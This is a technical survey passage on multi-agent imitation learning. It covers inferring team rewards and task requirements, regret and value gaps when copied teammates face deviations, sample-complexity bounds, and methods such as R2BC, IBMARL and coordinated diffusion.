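An observer would want to know the reward in these cases, since a table of old route choices has no entry for a new road. But regret compares a player's own options while the others' actions stay fixed, so the term for the others' actions cancels here too. The simulated drivers followed a plan that maximised the welfare of all seven. In a longer version of the work, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) acknowledge that the method could not learn this behaviour exactly without further constraints.

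The longer version also uses real data on six hotel chains in 40 Texas counties over 15 years to predict which chains would open or close a hotel in each quarter. The inverse equilibrium method improved on simple frequencies by 6.3%, compared with 4.3% for a method that ignored the strategic interaction and 2.6% for logistic regression. All three were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, so the difference came from predicting which chain it would be.

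Yu and colleagues wanted an explicit reward for each agent in larger problems. Their method builds on the classifiers of Song and colleagues, which learn to tell demonstrations from copies. When the copies become perfect, such a classifier outputs one half everywhere and says nothing about what the demonstrators wanted. Yu and colleagues therefore gave it the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q),

where q is the probability that the copy gives to the action. D is now one half when f equals log q, so f still shows which actions the demonstrators preferred. They split f into a reward estimate and a shaping term like the one with Φ above, so that the shaping term can absorb bonuses that don't affect behaviour.

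Their method also needed a model of how rewards lead to joint behaviour. In it, the agents take turns revising their actions, each making a noisy choice given the others' current actions, until the frequencies of the joint actions settle. In the doorway problem, with one point for matching and β = 3, the pair would choose the same doorway 95% of the time and use both doorways equally often. This models a coordinated team but doesn't specify the signal that coordinates it. The copies still draw their actions independently given the state, so they could jam the sofa as before.

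With 200 demonstrations of three agents covering three landmarks, the copies scored −47.5, compared with −52.8 for Song and colleagues' method and −43.2 for the experts. In a competitive game, the inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for the older method. As described, the newer algorithm estimates each agent's reward from only the state and that agent's own action. It therefore assumes, without testing, that the reward does not depend on the other agents' current actions. A high correlation on typical runs is also weak evidence that the inferred rewards are accurate in situations the agents rarely reach.

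### Leaders and followers among mice

Yu and colleagues' method has to run its copies in the environment, which is impossible when the demonstrators are animals and nobody has a realistic simulator. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards from a fixed set of recordings. It describes each state by learned features and gives each agent its own weights on them. For every action, it estimates the features the agent will accumulate later, averaging over what the others usually do. Training adjusts these estimates so that they are consistent from one step to the next and the recorded actions score higher than alternatives.

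The table compares average scores in two simulated games. In the first, two agents cooperate to cover two landmarks. In the second, called Gems, a player can collect private gems worth 1 or join the other player to collect a purple gem worth 6. Half of the Gems demonstrations were cooperative and half competitive.

| | Landmarks | Gems |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | −21.6 | 3.58 |
| Zhang and colleagues | −21.8 | 2.95 |
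| Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning, a 2025 method | −28.1 | 2.59 |
| Yu and colleagues | −22.1 | 0.52 |

Yu and colleagues' method learned only the competitive behaviour in Gems. In versions with continuous movement, Zhang and colleagues' inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at between 0.34 and 0.83, but the two agreed less well on the ranking of individual steps (0.29 to 0.40). In continuous Gems, the copies earned more than the demonstrators (3.98 against 3.34). Zhang and colleagues count this as matching the experts, but it may mean that the copies cooperated more often than the demonstrators did.

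Zhang and colleagues then studied five pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to obtain a reward. In each pair, one mouse had come to lead and the other to follow. The leaders' inferred reward function depended mainly on their own location, while the followers' rose sharply when they were close to their partner. The researchers had allowed the reward function to depend only on the two mice's positions and the distance between them, because otherwise too many reward functions would fit the behavior.

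The difference between leaders and followers is the most convincing part of this result. It is less clear that the followers valued closeness for its own sake, since being together was also required for the reward. The inferred value of the partner's position warrants even more caution. A mouse cannot change where its partner goes at that same moment, so this part of the reward is another case of the others'-actions term, and it can be inferred only from the mouse's influence on its partner's later moves. Zhang and colleagues claim only to find rewards compatible with the behaviour.

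### Working out what a task needs

Reusing a team's way of dividing work may not require knowing the team's reward. A record of who got which job can be enough to infer what each job required, and these requirements can then guide the choice of members in a different team.

The usual model describes team members by their traits. Suppose an expert has twice sent robots to clear debris and look for survivors, using carts and drones the first time and haulers and scouts the second.

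| Robot | Lifts (kg) | Searches (m² per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Cart | 30 | 20 |
| Drone | 5 | 40 |
| Hauler | 45 | 5 |
| Scout | 5 | 25 |

Call this table Q, and let X be the table of how many robots of each kind went to each task. Their product, Y = XQ, is the total of each trait that each task received. For example, one cart and two drones can lift 30 + 2 × 5 = 40 kg and search 20 + 2 × 40 = 100 m² per minute.

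| Task | Robots sent | Total lift | Total search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris, first team | 3 carts | 90 | 60 |
| Debris, second team | 2 haulers | 90 | 10 |
| Survivors, first team | 1 cart, 2 drones | 40 | 100 |
| Survivors, second team | 4 scouts | 20 | 100 |

The expert never used the same robots twice, but always assigned 90 kg of lift to clearing debris and 100 m² per minute to the search. A third team has mules, which each lift 18 kg and search 10 m² per minute, and hawks, which each lift 2 kg and search 50 m² per minute. Five mules can clear the debris and two hawks can look for survivors, although no demonstration included either kind of robot.

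Adding up the robots' traits works for lifting capacity but not for speed, since adding a second slow robot doesn't make a team faster. *Resource-Aware Adaptation of Heterogeneous Strategies for Coalition Formation* (Srikanthan and Ravichandar, 2021) instead counts the robots whose speed is above a threshold.

### Several ways to do the same job

Averaging Y over the demonstrations fails to recover a requirement if experts have more than one good strategy. For example, a team can search an area with slow robots that see far or with fast ones that see only nearby. Srikanthan and Ravichandar therefore group the trait totals for each task into clusters and treat the average of each cluster as a separate strategy. For a new team, an optimiser chooses strategies and members for all the tasks at once, because robots sent to one task are not available for another.

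In simulations with 240 demonstrations, the method found the three strategies that Srikanthan and Ravichandar had built into each task. Choosing members for a new team took 11 seconds on average, compared with almost 18 minutes when every demonstration counted as its own strategy. They then used nine demonstrations from *StarCraft II* to form armies from ten new teams, some of which included a kind of unit absent from the demonstrations. The armies lost only two battles, both because the team had too few resources.

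Simulated emergency tasks showed most clearly what averaging can do.

| Method | Successful assignments |
|---|---|
| Strategies chosen to suit the team | 100% |
| Strategies chosen at random | 35.7% |
| Random assignment | 19.7% |
| One average strategy | 0% |

One task was to move debris. One strategy used five ground robots and the other used five aerial ones. Averaging the two gives two and a half of each, which satisfies neither strategy. Srikanthan and Ravichandar designed the tasks to have distinct strategies, so the gap would probably be smaller in data where experts' choices overlap.

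### Requirements and surpluses

In the example with carts and drones, the searches for survivors received 30 kg of lift on average. A method that treats this average as a minimum would send two mules along with the two hawks, although the search may involve no lifting. Mallampati and Ravichandar (2023), in *Inferring Implicit Trait Preferences for Task Allocation in Heterogeneous Teams*, try to work out which traits the expert cared about. They assume that an expert who needs a trait will supply a consistent amount of it. They measure this consistency by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For clearing debris, it is 0 for lift and 0.71 for search.

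But a trait can also be consistent across recordings just because every available team had plenty of it. Suppose every robot has a battery that lasts ten hours, and the expert always sends four robots. Each recording then shows exactly 40 battery-hours, which looks like a requirement even if the job takes 20 minutes.

Mallampati and Ravichandar therefore also measure how much the trait varies among the available robots. They combine the two measures in a weight,

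w = (D / 2) cos(2V + 0.5) + 0.5,

where D is the coefficient of variation among the robots and V is the one among the amounts the task received. A weight near 1 means that the trait matters, a weight near 0 means that it does not, and 0.5 means that the data do not say. For batteries, D is zero, so the weight is 0.5. For clearing debris, lift gets a weight of 0.85 and search gets 0.40. For finding survivors, search gets 0.74 and lift gets 0.66, so two demonstrations are not enough to separate them clearly.

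In simulations with three traits, the method always ranked the traits in the correct order of importance when given 1,000 demonstrations, and did so 81% of the time when given 100. Using the weights produced better assignments than treating all traits equally. Correcting for availability helped less, and its improvement over consistency alone was statistically significant in only one of three tasks. The simulated experts chose members by minimising a weighted mismatch, exactly as the method assumes.

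The other test used ratings of about 3,600 players from the video game *FIFA 20*. The method had to assign 11 players to forward, midfield, defence or goal, and was judged by whether its assignments matched the positions listed in the data. Using only the 12 most important of 37 traits, it was as accurate as a method that gave all 37 equal weight, and took less than half the time. The method still tries to match the average traits of players in each position, so a striker who finishes much better than the average striker counts as a worse match. Mallampati and Ravichandar acknowledge that their method cannot handle traits for which more is better.

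A weight of 0.5 prevents a false conclusion about the batteries but doesn't show how much battery the job needs, because successful assignments show only which amounts were enough. If every debris team could lift at least 90 kg, the true requirement could be 90 kg or only 20 kg. Observing a team that could lift only 60 kg would narrow the range, whether the team succeeded or failed, provided the job was otherwise the same.

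### Which job comes next?

The trait model assigns all the tasks at once. A ward manager or a dispatcher repeatedly decides which job comes next, and the order can matter as much as who does the work. *Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) learns such decisions from comparisons. Suppose four patients are waiting and the manager sends a nurse to Carol. That choice gives three comparisons, one between Carol and each of the other patients, and Carol wins all three. A classifier learns to predict the winner of each pair from differences in features such as urgency and distance. For a new decision, the program compares all the waiting jobs in pairs and chooses the one that does best overall. A separate classifier decides whether to start a job now or wait.

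One decision among 20 jobs gives 19 comparisons, so the method makes good use of a small dataset. The program also does not have to work out a reward or search through all possible schedules. Gombolay and colleagues tested the method on artificial scheduling problems and on recordings of experts assigning weapons to targets. As with traits, the options the experts had limit what the program can learn. If the most urgent patient was always also the nearest, the comparisons cannot show whether the manager chose by urgency or by distance.

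## Does the copied team cope when a member does something new?

Recordings of a team show only how its members handled situations that came up, just as a scheduling program can learn only from the choices its manager faced. If Alice and Rob carried a heavy box together and Alice never let go halfway across the room, the recordings don't show what Rob would have done if she had. He might have put his end down, held it up and waited, or called for help.

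A team's structure includes how each member would respond if another lapsed, left or took advantage, and these responses may be why the team runs smoothly. Perhaps Alice keeps hold of the box because she knows Rob would stop work if she dropped it. The better the team works, the less often anyone triggers these responses, so recordings of a good team may show almost none of them. Copies of Alice and Rob could repeat everything the pair did and still react badly the first time one of them does something new.

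### Value gap and regret gap

Tang and colleagues consider a navigation app that learns to route drivers by imitating an older app. Let J_i(σ) be the total reward that driver i can expect if everyone follows the recommendations σ, and let σ_E be the older app's recommendations. The value gap is the most that any driver loses by the change of app:

value gap = maxᵢ [J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ)].

This assumes that all drivers obey. A driver in a hurry may not, so let φ be a deviation, a rule that replaces recommended actions with others, such as "when told to take the ring road, drive through the centre". An app's regret is the most that any one driver could gain from such a rule while the others keep obeying:

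R(σ) = max over i and φ of [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ)].

The regret gap, R(σ) − R(σ_E), is the extra temptation to disobey that the new app creates. If the regret is zero, the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium, as a shared coin toss does for the sofa movers. If the members also draw their actions independently, the recommendations form a Nash equilibrium. The regret of a product policy is also called the Nash gap.

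A copy can do well on regret and badly on value, or the reverse. Copies of Alice and Rob that both stand still forever have zero regret but deliver nothing. Tang and colleagues prove that a copy with the same regret as the original under every possible reward, with every deviation allowed, must also have the same value, but having the same value does not guarantee the same regret.

For someone who works alone, the two gaps are equal. Alice's regret is then how far her policy falls short of the best possible one, and the best possible policy is the same for her and her copy. The gaps differ only when somebody else has to react to the deviation.

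### Where the extra regret comes from

Suppose that a driver can expect the following rewards.

| | Everyone obeys | One driver takes a detour |
|---|---|---|
| Older app | 10 | 9 |
| Copy | 10 | 14 |

The value gap is zero, but under the copy the driver gains 4 by disobeying. Tang and colleagues split this gain into three terms:

J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ) = [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ_E, φ)] + [J_i(σ_E, φ) − J_i(σ_E)] + [J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ)].

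With the numbers in the table, this is (14 − 9) + (9 − 10) + (10 − 10) = 5 − 1 + 0. The last term is the ordinary value gap for this driver, which imitation can reduce. The middle term is what the driver could gain from the detour under the older app, which no imitator can change. The problem comes entirely from the first term, which compares how the two apps treat everyone once a driver has disobeyed. Perhaps the older app would then have sent other traffic through the centre. The copy learned from demonstrations that include no driver there at that hour, so its recommendations are guesses.

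Tang and colleagues also construct a game in which this term grows with the length of the task. It has two members, each with three actions. In every recorded run, both take action 1 at the start and then follow a path that earns nothing. If member 1 takes action 2 instead, the pair reaches a state that appears in no recorded run. The original members would both take action 3 there and return to the path that earns nothing, but the copies both take action 1. If member 1 takes action 2 again while the copy of member 2 takes action 1, the pair enters a path that earns one point in nearly every remaining step.

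The copied pair has the same occupancy measure as the original pair, so the value gap is zero for any reward. The original pair has zero regret, but the copied pair has a regret of H − 2, or 98 points in a task of 100 steps. No number of recordings would give the imitator a reason to choose action 3 over action 1 in the off-path state.

The two members share their reward in this game, so Member 1's deviation earns both of them 98 points that the original pair would have missed. The example proves that the copy is no longer an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the copied pair is a much worse team, because the regret is a missed opportunity rather than damage. The copied pair would do worse in a similar game where the original pair's reaction in the off-path state led back to a rewarding path and the copy's did not. An imitator could not detect that difference from the recordings either.

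### Recording every state, or asking the team

The copied team can react correctly to a deviation only if it has some information about the states the deviation leads to. Tang and colleagues analyse two sources of this information: demonstrations that cover every state, and an original team (or its coordinator) that is available to answer questions.

The bounds depend on the number of steps H, the imitation error ε, the coverage β and the recoverability u. Coverage is the share of time the original team spends in the state it visits least. Recoverability limits how much reward a single joint action can gain or lose if the original team acts for the rest of the run. It is small if the team can recover from any one mistake, and it can be as large as H if the team can't recover from some mistakes, such as a car crash.

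| Method | What it requires | Regret gap, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the joint policy | Coverage of every state | εuH/β |
| Matching occupancy measures | Coverage of every state | εuH/β |
| MALICE | Coverage of every state | εuH |
| BLADES | An expert who answers questions | εuH |

Coverage is hard to achieve. The box task Movers has 38,988 visible states, so β is at most 1/38,988, even if the team divides its time equally among them. The first two bounds are then at least about 39,000 times as large as the last two.

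Occupancy matching does no better than cloning when a team member does something new. It has the advantage for a single agent because it lets the copy practise, but practice does not show a team of copies how the original team would have reacted to a deviation.

MALICE removes β from the bound by giving more weight to errors in states that are rare in the recordings but common after a deviation. If the team would be in some state 20% of the time after a deviation, but is in it only 1% of the time in the recordings, errors there count 20 times as much. Coverage still matters because ε is now the weighted error, which takes many recordings to estimate well when a few recorded moments get great weight.

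BLADES extends DAgger by having one member deviate while the copied team acts, and it repeats this for every member and every possible deviation. A deviation can keep or replace each recommended action in each state, so even with ten states and two actions, a member has 2²⁰ (about a million) possible deviations. Tang and colleagues present both methods as theory and leave practical versions to others.

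The proofs for both methods bound the difference between the copied and original teams after a deviation in either direction, so they also apply to a lapse that benefits nobody.

### Seeing where a team goes but not what it does

Full coverage helps only if the recording contains the right information about each state. Bergerault and colleagues show that if the original team plays a Nash equilibrium that visits every state, a copy that matches its occupancy measure over states and actions has a Nash gap of zero. This follows from their result that this measure determines the policy in every state the team visits.

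The guarantee fails without the actions. In their three-state game, a good pair visits each state as often as a bad pair does. With a discount factor of 0.9, discounted rewards over the whole run add up to ten times the average reward per step, so the expert pair's value is about 6.7 and the copied pair's is −10. The copied pair is far from an equilibrium, because one member could gain almost 17 points by switching to the other action.

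In this game, the failure is visible even without strategic behaviour, because the copied pair does badly when everyone follows the learned policy.

Recording a team with a camera or a tracking system leaves out the actions, which is a problem because very different play can produce the same heat map of where players stood. Keeping the order of the positions removes much of the ambiguity, but not when different actions lead to the same movement. For example, two people can slide a table across a room by pushing together, or one can push while the other resists a little. The table follows the same route either way, so a copy trained only on its position might learn to waste half of the effort. Telling the two cases apart would take a force sensor in the handles rather than more hours of video.

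### When a small copying error is enough

Ordinary cloning does give a guarantee against deviations in one kind of game. A member has a dominant strategy if the same policy is best for that member whatever the others do. If this is true of every member of the original team, Bergerault and colleagues prove that

Nash gap ≤ 2nε / (1 − γ)²,

where n is the number of members and ε is the cloning error of the worst-copied member, averaged over the states that the original team visited. For two members and a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.0025 guarantees a gap of no more than 1, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 20. With ten members, the same guarantee needs an error of 0.0005.

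If each original member's policy is a dominant strategy, the proof does not need data from states the original team never reaches. Normally, the analyst has to find each member's best deviation against the copies, and that deviation may lead to such states. A dominant strategy is already a best response to the copies, so it is enough to know how much better the original policy does than its copy.

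This condition holds mainly for teams whose members hardly need one another. When Alice and Rob each carry light boxes for a point apiece, carrying is best for Alice whatever Rob does. If the boxes are heavy, lifting helps only if Rob lifts too. Similarly, the best doorway for one sofa mover depends on which doorway the other chooses.

Bergerault and colleagues extend the bound to other games by adding a term δ(ε), which measures how far a member's best response can shift when the others are copied with error ε. Suppose each member gains 1 from lifting together and loses 1 from lifting alone. If both always lift, Alice's best choice is still to lift when Rob is replaced by a copy that lifts 98% of the time. In another equilibrium, each lifts at random half of the time. If Rob's copy then lifts 49% of the time, Alice's best choice is never to lift. Rewarding some randomness, for instance,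 should reduce such jumps by making the members' choices change more gradually.

For games in general, the size of the copying error is a poor indicator of the Nash gap. Even when the game is fully known, computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient general method for that. A trainer therefore cannot simply convert a falling loss into a measure of how well the team will cope when a member deviates.

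### How many recordings, and how many questions?

The recordings show some states only occasionally. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this matters with a concentrability coefficient. For each state, it divides how often the state occurs after a deviation by how often it occurs in the recordings, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. If a deviation leads to a state in half of all runs and one recording in a thousand shows it, the ratio for that state is 500. If no recording shows it, the ratio is infinite.

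The main analysis concerns two opponents in a zero-sum game, whose recorded behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. The coefficient first included only deviations that were best responses to the real opponent. When this version is infinite, no method that learns from recordings alone can guarantee a small Nash gap. Whether a finite value was enough remained open until the follow-up paper.

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, used a three-state game to show that a copied player can fail when another player does something new. From the first state, player 2 chooses whether the players go to a quiet state, where nothing happens, or to a contest that resembles matching pennies. The real player 1 would win the contest on average, so player 2 always chooses the quiet state, and the demonstrations contain no data on the contest for a copy of player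 1 to learn from. If the copy always shows heads, for example, player 2 can enter the contest and exploit the copy.

Entering the contest would be foolish against the real player 1, so the first version of the coefficient leaves it out. The more relevant version, C_max, also includes the best responses to any policy that a learner might produce. When C_max is infinite, for every passive method there is a game of this kind in which the method's expected Nash gap is at least (H − 1)/60. A newcomer to a team may make the same move because they don't know how the old members would react.

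When C_max is finite, an imitator needs a number of recordings at least proportional to C_max/ε² to reach a Nash gap of ε. Telling apart two contests whose values differ by ε takes about 1/ε² observations of the contest, and only about one recording in C_max contains such an observation. If C_max is 1,000 and the target gap is 0.1, the imitator needs at least roughly 100,000 recordings, ignoring constants.

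Behaviour cloning needs at most a number of demonstrations proportional to C_max²/ε², multiplied by factors for the size and length of the game. Freihaut and colleagues call it rate-optimal because its dependence on ε matches that of the best possible passive method. A better passive method might reduce the dependence on C_max from quadratic to linear, but it could not make up for recordings that lack the necessary states.

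Asking the experts removes the coefficient altogether. The table shows how the guaranteed amount of data grows when the target gap is halved.

| Method | What the learner can use | Growth in data or questions |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Recordings, with C_max finite | 4 times |
| MAIL-BRO | Expert answers and a program that computes best responses | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | Expert answers | 256 times |
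| MAIL-WARM | Expert answers | 4 times |

MAIL-WARM, the method in the sequel, collects its data before it starts imitating. It keeps one expert in place and trains a stand-in for the other player to reach each state at each step, rewarding it only for getting there. The stand-in then plays a random choice of the policies from this training, while the method records how the real expert responds. After doing the same with the players' positions reversed, it applies ordinary behaviour cloning to the new recordings. These cover the states that any deviation could lead to, so the method does not need to predict which deviation will be profitable.

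The guarantee is still too loose for planning an experiment. It contains the factor H⁷S³A³, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. For a game with 72 states, four actions and ten steps, this factor is 2.4 × 10¹⁴ even before dividing by ε². In tests on a game of that size, a race to one corner of a three-by-three grid, MAIL-WARM reduced the Nash gap with far fewer questions than MURMAIL did. The gap for behaviour cloning levelled off above zero however much data it had, though at a lower value when the recordings mixed several equilibria and so covered more states.

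Freihaut and colleagues extend their approach to games with any number of players and any rewards, so it could in principle apply to a cooperating team. As with DAgger, the practical obstacle is that real team members would have to take part while a stand-in deliberately led them into every awkward situation it could find.

### Unfamiliar states that resemble familiar ones

These results treat each state as unrelated to the others. In practice, someone who has seen Rob react when Alice drops a box near the door can guess how he will react if she drops one near the window. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) analyses games in which states share features. In these games, a smaller coefficient replaces C_max, because a recording can also provide information about states with features similar to those it shows.

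Choosing the features is difficult. If all states have identical features, the coefficient is 1, its lowest possible value, but the copy must behave the same way everywhere. Giving every state its own feature means that nothing learned in one state carries over to another. In the grid race, cloning failed with separate features for each state and also with 80 features that described how states resemble one another. It succeeded with 262 features from a linear neural network, which brought the Nash gap to zero. There is no way to tell from the recordings alone which features will work, since the clones that failed had also fitted their training data perfectly.

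Viano and colleagues also developed a questioning method for neural networks and tested it on Connect4, a game in which the first player can always force a win. The expert, a program that plays perfectly, moved first. The table shows how often its copies won against a near-optimal opponent and against five solvers with increasingly noisy play.

| Opponent | Cloning alone | With exploration and questions |
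|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 0% | 21% |
| Noise level 1 | 0% | 32% |
| Noise level 2 | 5% | 60% |
| Noise level 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Noise level 4 | 40% | 92% |
| Noise level 5 | 54% | 97% |

The original would have won every one of these games. The clone lost or drew almost half of them even against the noisiest opponent, which made mistakes but did not look for the clone's weaknesses. The clone's results improved as the noise increased, but an opponent that makes more mistakes is also easier to beat, so the improvement does not show that mistakes lead to more familiar positions.

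### Would a loyal teammate deviate?

Most of this theory concerns people who deviate because they gain by it. But Alice and Rob want the same boxes at the same flag, and a surgeon and an anaesthetist both want the operation to succeed. For such teams, the value gap is arguably the only gap that matters. Tang and colleagues consider it a reasonable objective when the members are not strategic.

But loyal members also make mistakes, which can lead to the same off-path states as a betrayal. If each of two members independently makes an unusual move in 1% of steps, at least one such move occurs in 87% of runs of 100 steps. Replacing a member has a similar effect. A new Rob who always sets off with his left foot, or expects Alice to give the signal, will take her copy into situations that the old Rob never caused, perhaps many times a day, even though he means to cooperate.

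Worst-case regret can still greatly overstate the harm from such accidents, because it assumes that someone finds the most profitable deviation and carries it out perfectly. In the game with a regret of 98 points, that deviation requires member 1 to take action 2 in two successive states. If each of these mistakes happens 1% of the time, both happen in one run in 10,000, and the average effect is a gain of about 0.01 points per run.

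Regret can also understate the harm. If Alice drops her end of a box, the original Rob would put his end down, losing 2 points, but his copy keeps pulling and breaks the box, losing 50. Alice gains nothing from either outcome, so neither adds to anyone's regret. For a loyal team, it makes more sense to list the likely lapses, estimate how much worse the copied team would do than the original after each one, and weight these losses by how often the lapses occur. The result is the first term of the decomposition with its sign reversed, averaged over plausible deviations instead of maximised over all of them.

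That measure also needs far fewer answers from the experts. Asking Rob what he would do if Alice tripped, stopped or picked up the wrong box might cover most of what will go wrong, without asking him about every state of the box task. However, people don't always do what they say they would do in an emergency.

Imperfect runs, which an engineer would be inclined to throw away, may already show some of how a team copes when a member does something new. Bergerault and colleagues suggest adding such runs to the expert demonstrations. If Alice stumbles and Rob recovers the box, the run shows how he responds to her mistake, which perfect runs can't show. The learner should then train Rob's copy on his recovery without training Alice's copy to stumble. Similarly, football matches in which a defender is sent off show how the other defenders divide up the space he leaves.

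## Can a team be taught without recording a team?

Perfect recordings don't show how to recover from mistakes, but a teacher can also demonstrate this. Suppose a person steers a robot copy of Rob with a gamepad while a half-trained copy of Alice wanders off course. The person has to work around her mistakes, and each correction becomes training data, even though no real team has ever performed the task. If such methods can teach teamwork, they help show what a recording of a real team adds.

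Another reason to avoid joint demonstrations is that one person cannot easily control several robots at once. In *R2BC*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) tried this with three robots and two game controllers. The demonstrator often attended to only one or two robots, or laid the controllers on a table and worked the sticks with both hands.

### One robot at a time

Their alternative, round-robin behaviour cloning (R2BC), repeats four steps:

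1. The person drives one robot for a whole run. The other robots follow their current policies, which are useless at first.
2. The program stores what the driven robot observed and did, in a dataset that only this robot will use.
3. The person moves on to the next robot, and returns to the first after driving the last.
4. After a set number of demonstrations, the program retrains every robot on its own dataset by ordinary behaviour cloning.

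The partners here make mistakes that they would not make in a joint demonstration, so the person has to show how to avoid a collision or recover when a box has been pushed badly. The datasets also keep the early demonstrations, so a robot partly learns to respond to teammates that have since improved.

Mattson and colleagues first tested R2BC with a synthetic demonstrator on four simulated tasks. In Navigation, three robots each reach their own goal without colliding. In Balance, three robots lift a beam with a package resting on it. In Buzz Wire, two robots attached to a ball guide it along a corridor without touching the walls. In Transport, three robots push a package too heavy for one. On every task, R2BC did at least as well as a network cloned from near-perfect joint demonstrations. It also roughly matched a version of DAgger whose expert could correct all the robots at once.

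The joint clone used one network for the whole team while R2BC gave each robot its own, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the demonstrations. Separate networks trained on the same joint demonstrations matched the single network on Navigation and Buzz Wire and clearly beat it on the other two tasks, so part of R2BC's advantage came from splitting the network. Better evidence for the teaching method comes from versions in which the robots not being driven stood still or moved at random throughout. These versions occasionally matched R2BC but were unreliable.

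The researchers then gave 240 demonstrations of each kind in simulation for two more tasks, and transferred the policies to three small wheeled robots. The table shows the ratio of R2BC's average reward to the joint clone's over five starting layouts. In some runs, a supervisor could take over a stuck robot for three seconds.

| Corrections allowed | Navigation | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 (p = 0.077) | 5.9 (p = 0.013) |
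| One | 3.92 (p = 0.009) | 5.84 (p = 0.011) |
| Two | 3.36 (p < 0.005) | 3.16 (p = 0.024) |

All the differences except the first are statistically significant at the 5% level. They support the claim that one person teaches better by driving one robot at a time, but they don't show that recordings of a skilled team would be worse, since the joint demonstrations came from someone struggling with two controllers.

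### Adding a reward

Cloning still tends to limit the robots to the demonstrator's level. Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove this limit with IBMARL, which requires a known reward for the team. Each robot keeps its R2BC policy, now frozen, and trains a second policy by reinforcement learning. At every step, each policy proposes an action. With three robots there are 2³ = 8 combinations of proposals, and networks called critics estimate the reward each would lead to. The team usually carries out the best-rated combination, which may use the R2BC policy's action for one robot and the newer policy's action for another.

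The critics need to see every robot's observations and actions, which would be inconvenient after training. IBMARL therefore also pulls each new policy towards the imitated action, with a strength proportional to

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q_imitation − Q_new) / β)),

where the two Q values are the critics' ratings of the team's imitated and new actions, and β sets how sharply g responds to the difference. If imitation leads by 2β, g is 0.88, and if the new policies lead by 2β, it is 0.12. After training, each robot runs its new policy alone.

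The table gives final scores on sparser-reward versions of the first three tasks and on Transport. For Balance, the score is the success rate.

| | Navigation | Buzz Wire | Balance | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic demonstrator | −17.9 | −71.2 | 37% | 37.2 |
| R2BC | −48.7 | −137.5 | 29% | 15.7 |
| Best other method using the demonstrations | −19.6 | −85.9 | 1% | 0.4 |
| IBMARL | −20.9 | −68.9 | 42% | 21.3 |

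IBMARL beat its demonstrator on two tasks, though only narrowly on Buzz Wire. Its largest advantage over the other methods was on Balance and Transport, where a team that cannot already cooperate almost never earns a reward to learn from. On Transport, it was essential to choose separately for each robot whether to use imitation. When the critics had to choose imitation for all the robots or for none, the score fell to 15.3, about the same as imitation alone.

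The only test with human demonstrations used Buzz Wire in simulation. One of the researchers gave 24 demonstrations, and 13 reached the goal. With these demonstrations, R2BC scored −143.4 and IBMARL scored −87.7, so even a rather poor teacher's demonstrations were useful.

The reward also affects which of the teacher's habits the robots keep. If a habit doesn't reduce the reward, the critics score both proposals equally and the pull towards imitation continues at half strength. The pull fades if the habit does reduce the reward, even if people who will work with the robots rely on it.

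### Skills learned alone

In R2BC, the teacher can see the other robots, but *Beyond Joint Demonstrations* (Yu, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) uses demonstrations in which each member does its own job with no teammates present. During team training, one classifier gives a member extra reward for acting as it did in the solo demonstrations. A second classifier reduces this extra reward when the action no longer has the same effect, for example because a teammate is standing in the way. The members have to learn cooperation from the task reward, since the solo demonstrations don't show it.

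They say solo demonstrations lack compatibility. If two agents must swap places and either of two paths will do, copies trained only on solo runs can clash, as the separately cloned sofa movers did.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Solo to Symphony*, separate learning a skill from choosing how to apply it in a team. In one of their tasks, three agents must cover three landmarks. A policy cloned from solo runs can reach one landmark, so each agent applies it to every landmark in turn and gets three candidate actions. Choosing among these at random caused frequent conflicts. A selector trained on the team's reward did about as well as a fixed assignment by agent number. The solo movements needed no adjustment in this task, so the team had to learn only who should go where. In harder tasks, such as two-legged robots carrying a package together, training also had to correct the movements.

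### Coordination written as a cost

Peters, Ferranti and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Diffusion*, leave the solo policies unchanged and coordinate them only when the robots act. The user writes a cost function J that gives high values to bad joint actions. For two robots, the joint policy is

π(a | s) ∝ exp(−J(s, a) / λ) × p₁(a₁ | s₁) × p₂(a₂ | s₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the solo policies and λ controls how much the cost matters. Suppose each of two robot arms reaches for a cube half of the time and otherwise holds back. Left alone, they both reach or both hold back in half of all cases. If J is 4λ for those two combinations and zero for the others, exactly one arm reaches 98% of the time.

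The exponential factor plays the part that the copula density played earlier, but a person writes it instead of fitting it to joint recordings. The cost function that would reproduce a desired joint policy π* exactly is

J* = λ log(p₁p₂ / π*) + a constant.

To write the cost function, the user must already know how the team coordinates. The function also cannot produce an action that has zero probability under the solo policies, so it could not make an arm hold back if neither arm had learned to. In the experiments, half of the solo demonstrations showed an arm returning to its resting position to leave room for an absent second arm, so the solo data also contained some knowledge of teamwork.

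The solo policies are diffusion policies, like those in MIMIC-D. At each denoising step, the method draws many candidate joint plans, computes their costs and shifts the partly denoised plan towards those with lower costs. In the main task, two arms had to move a cube across a table too wide for either to reach across. The cost combined the cube's distance from the goal, its distance from the nearer arm, and a penalty for bringing the arms too close together. With this guidance, one arm put the cube down where the other could reach it. Peters and colleagues demonstrated this on real arms and measured performance in simulation.

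| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 200 solo demonstrations, with the new method | 88% |
| 200 joint demonstrations, with an older form of guidance | 54% |
| 1,000 joint demonstrations, with the older guidance | 92% |

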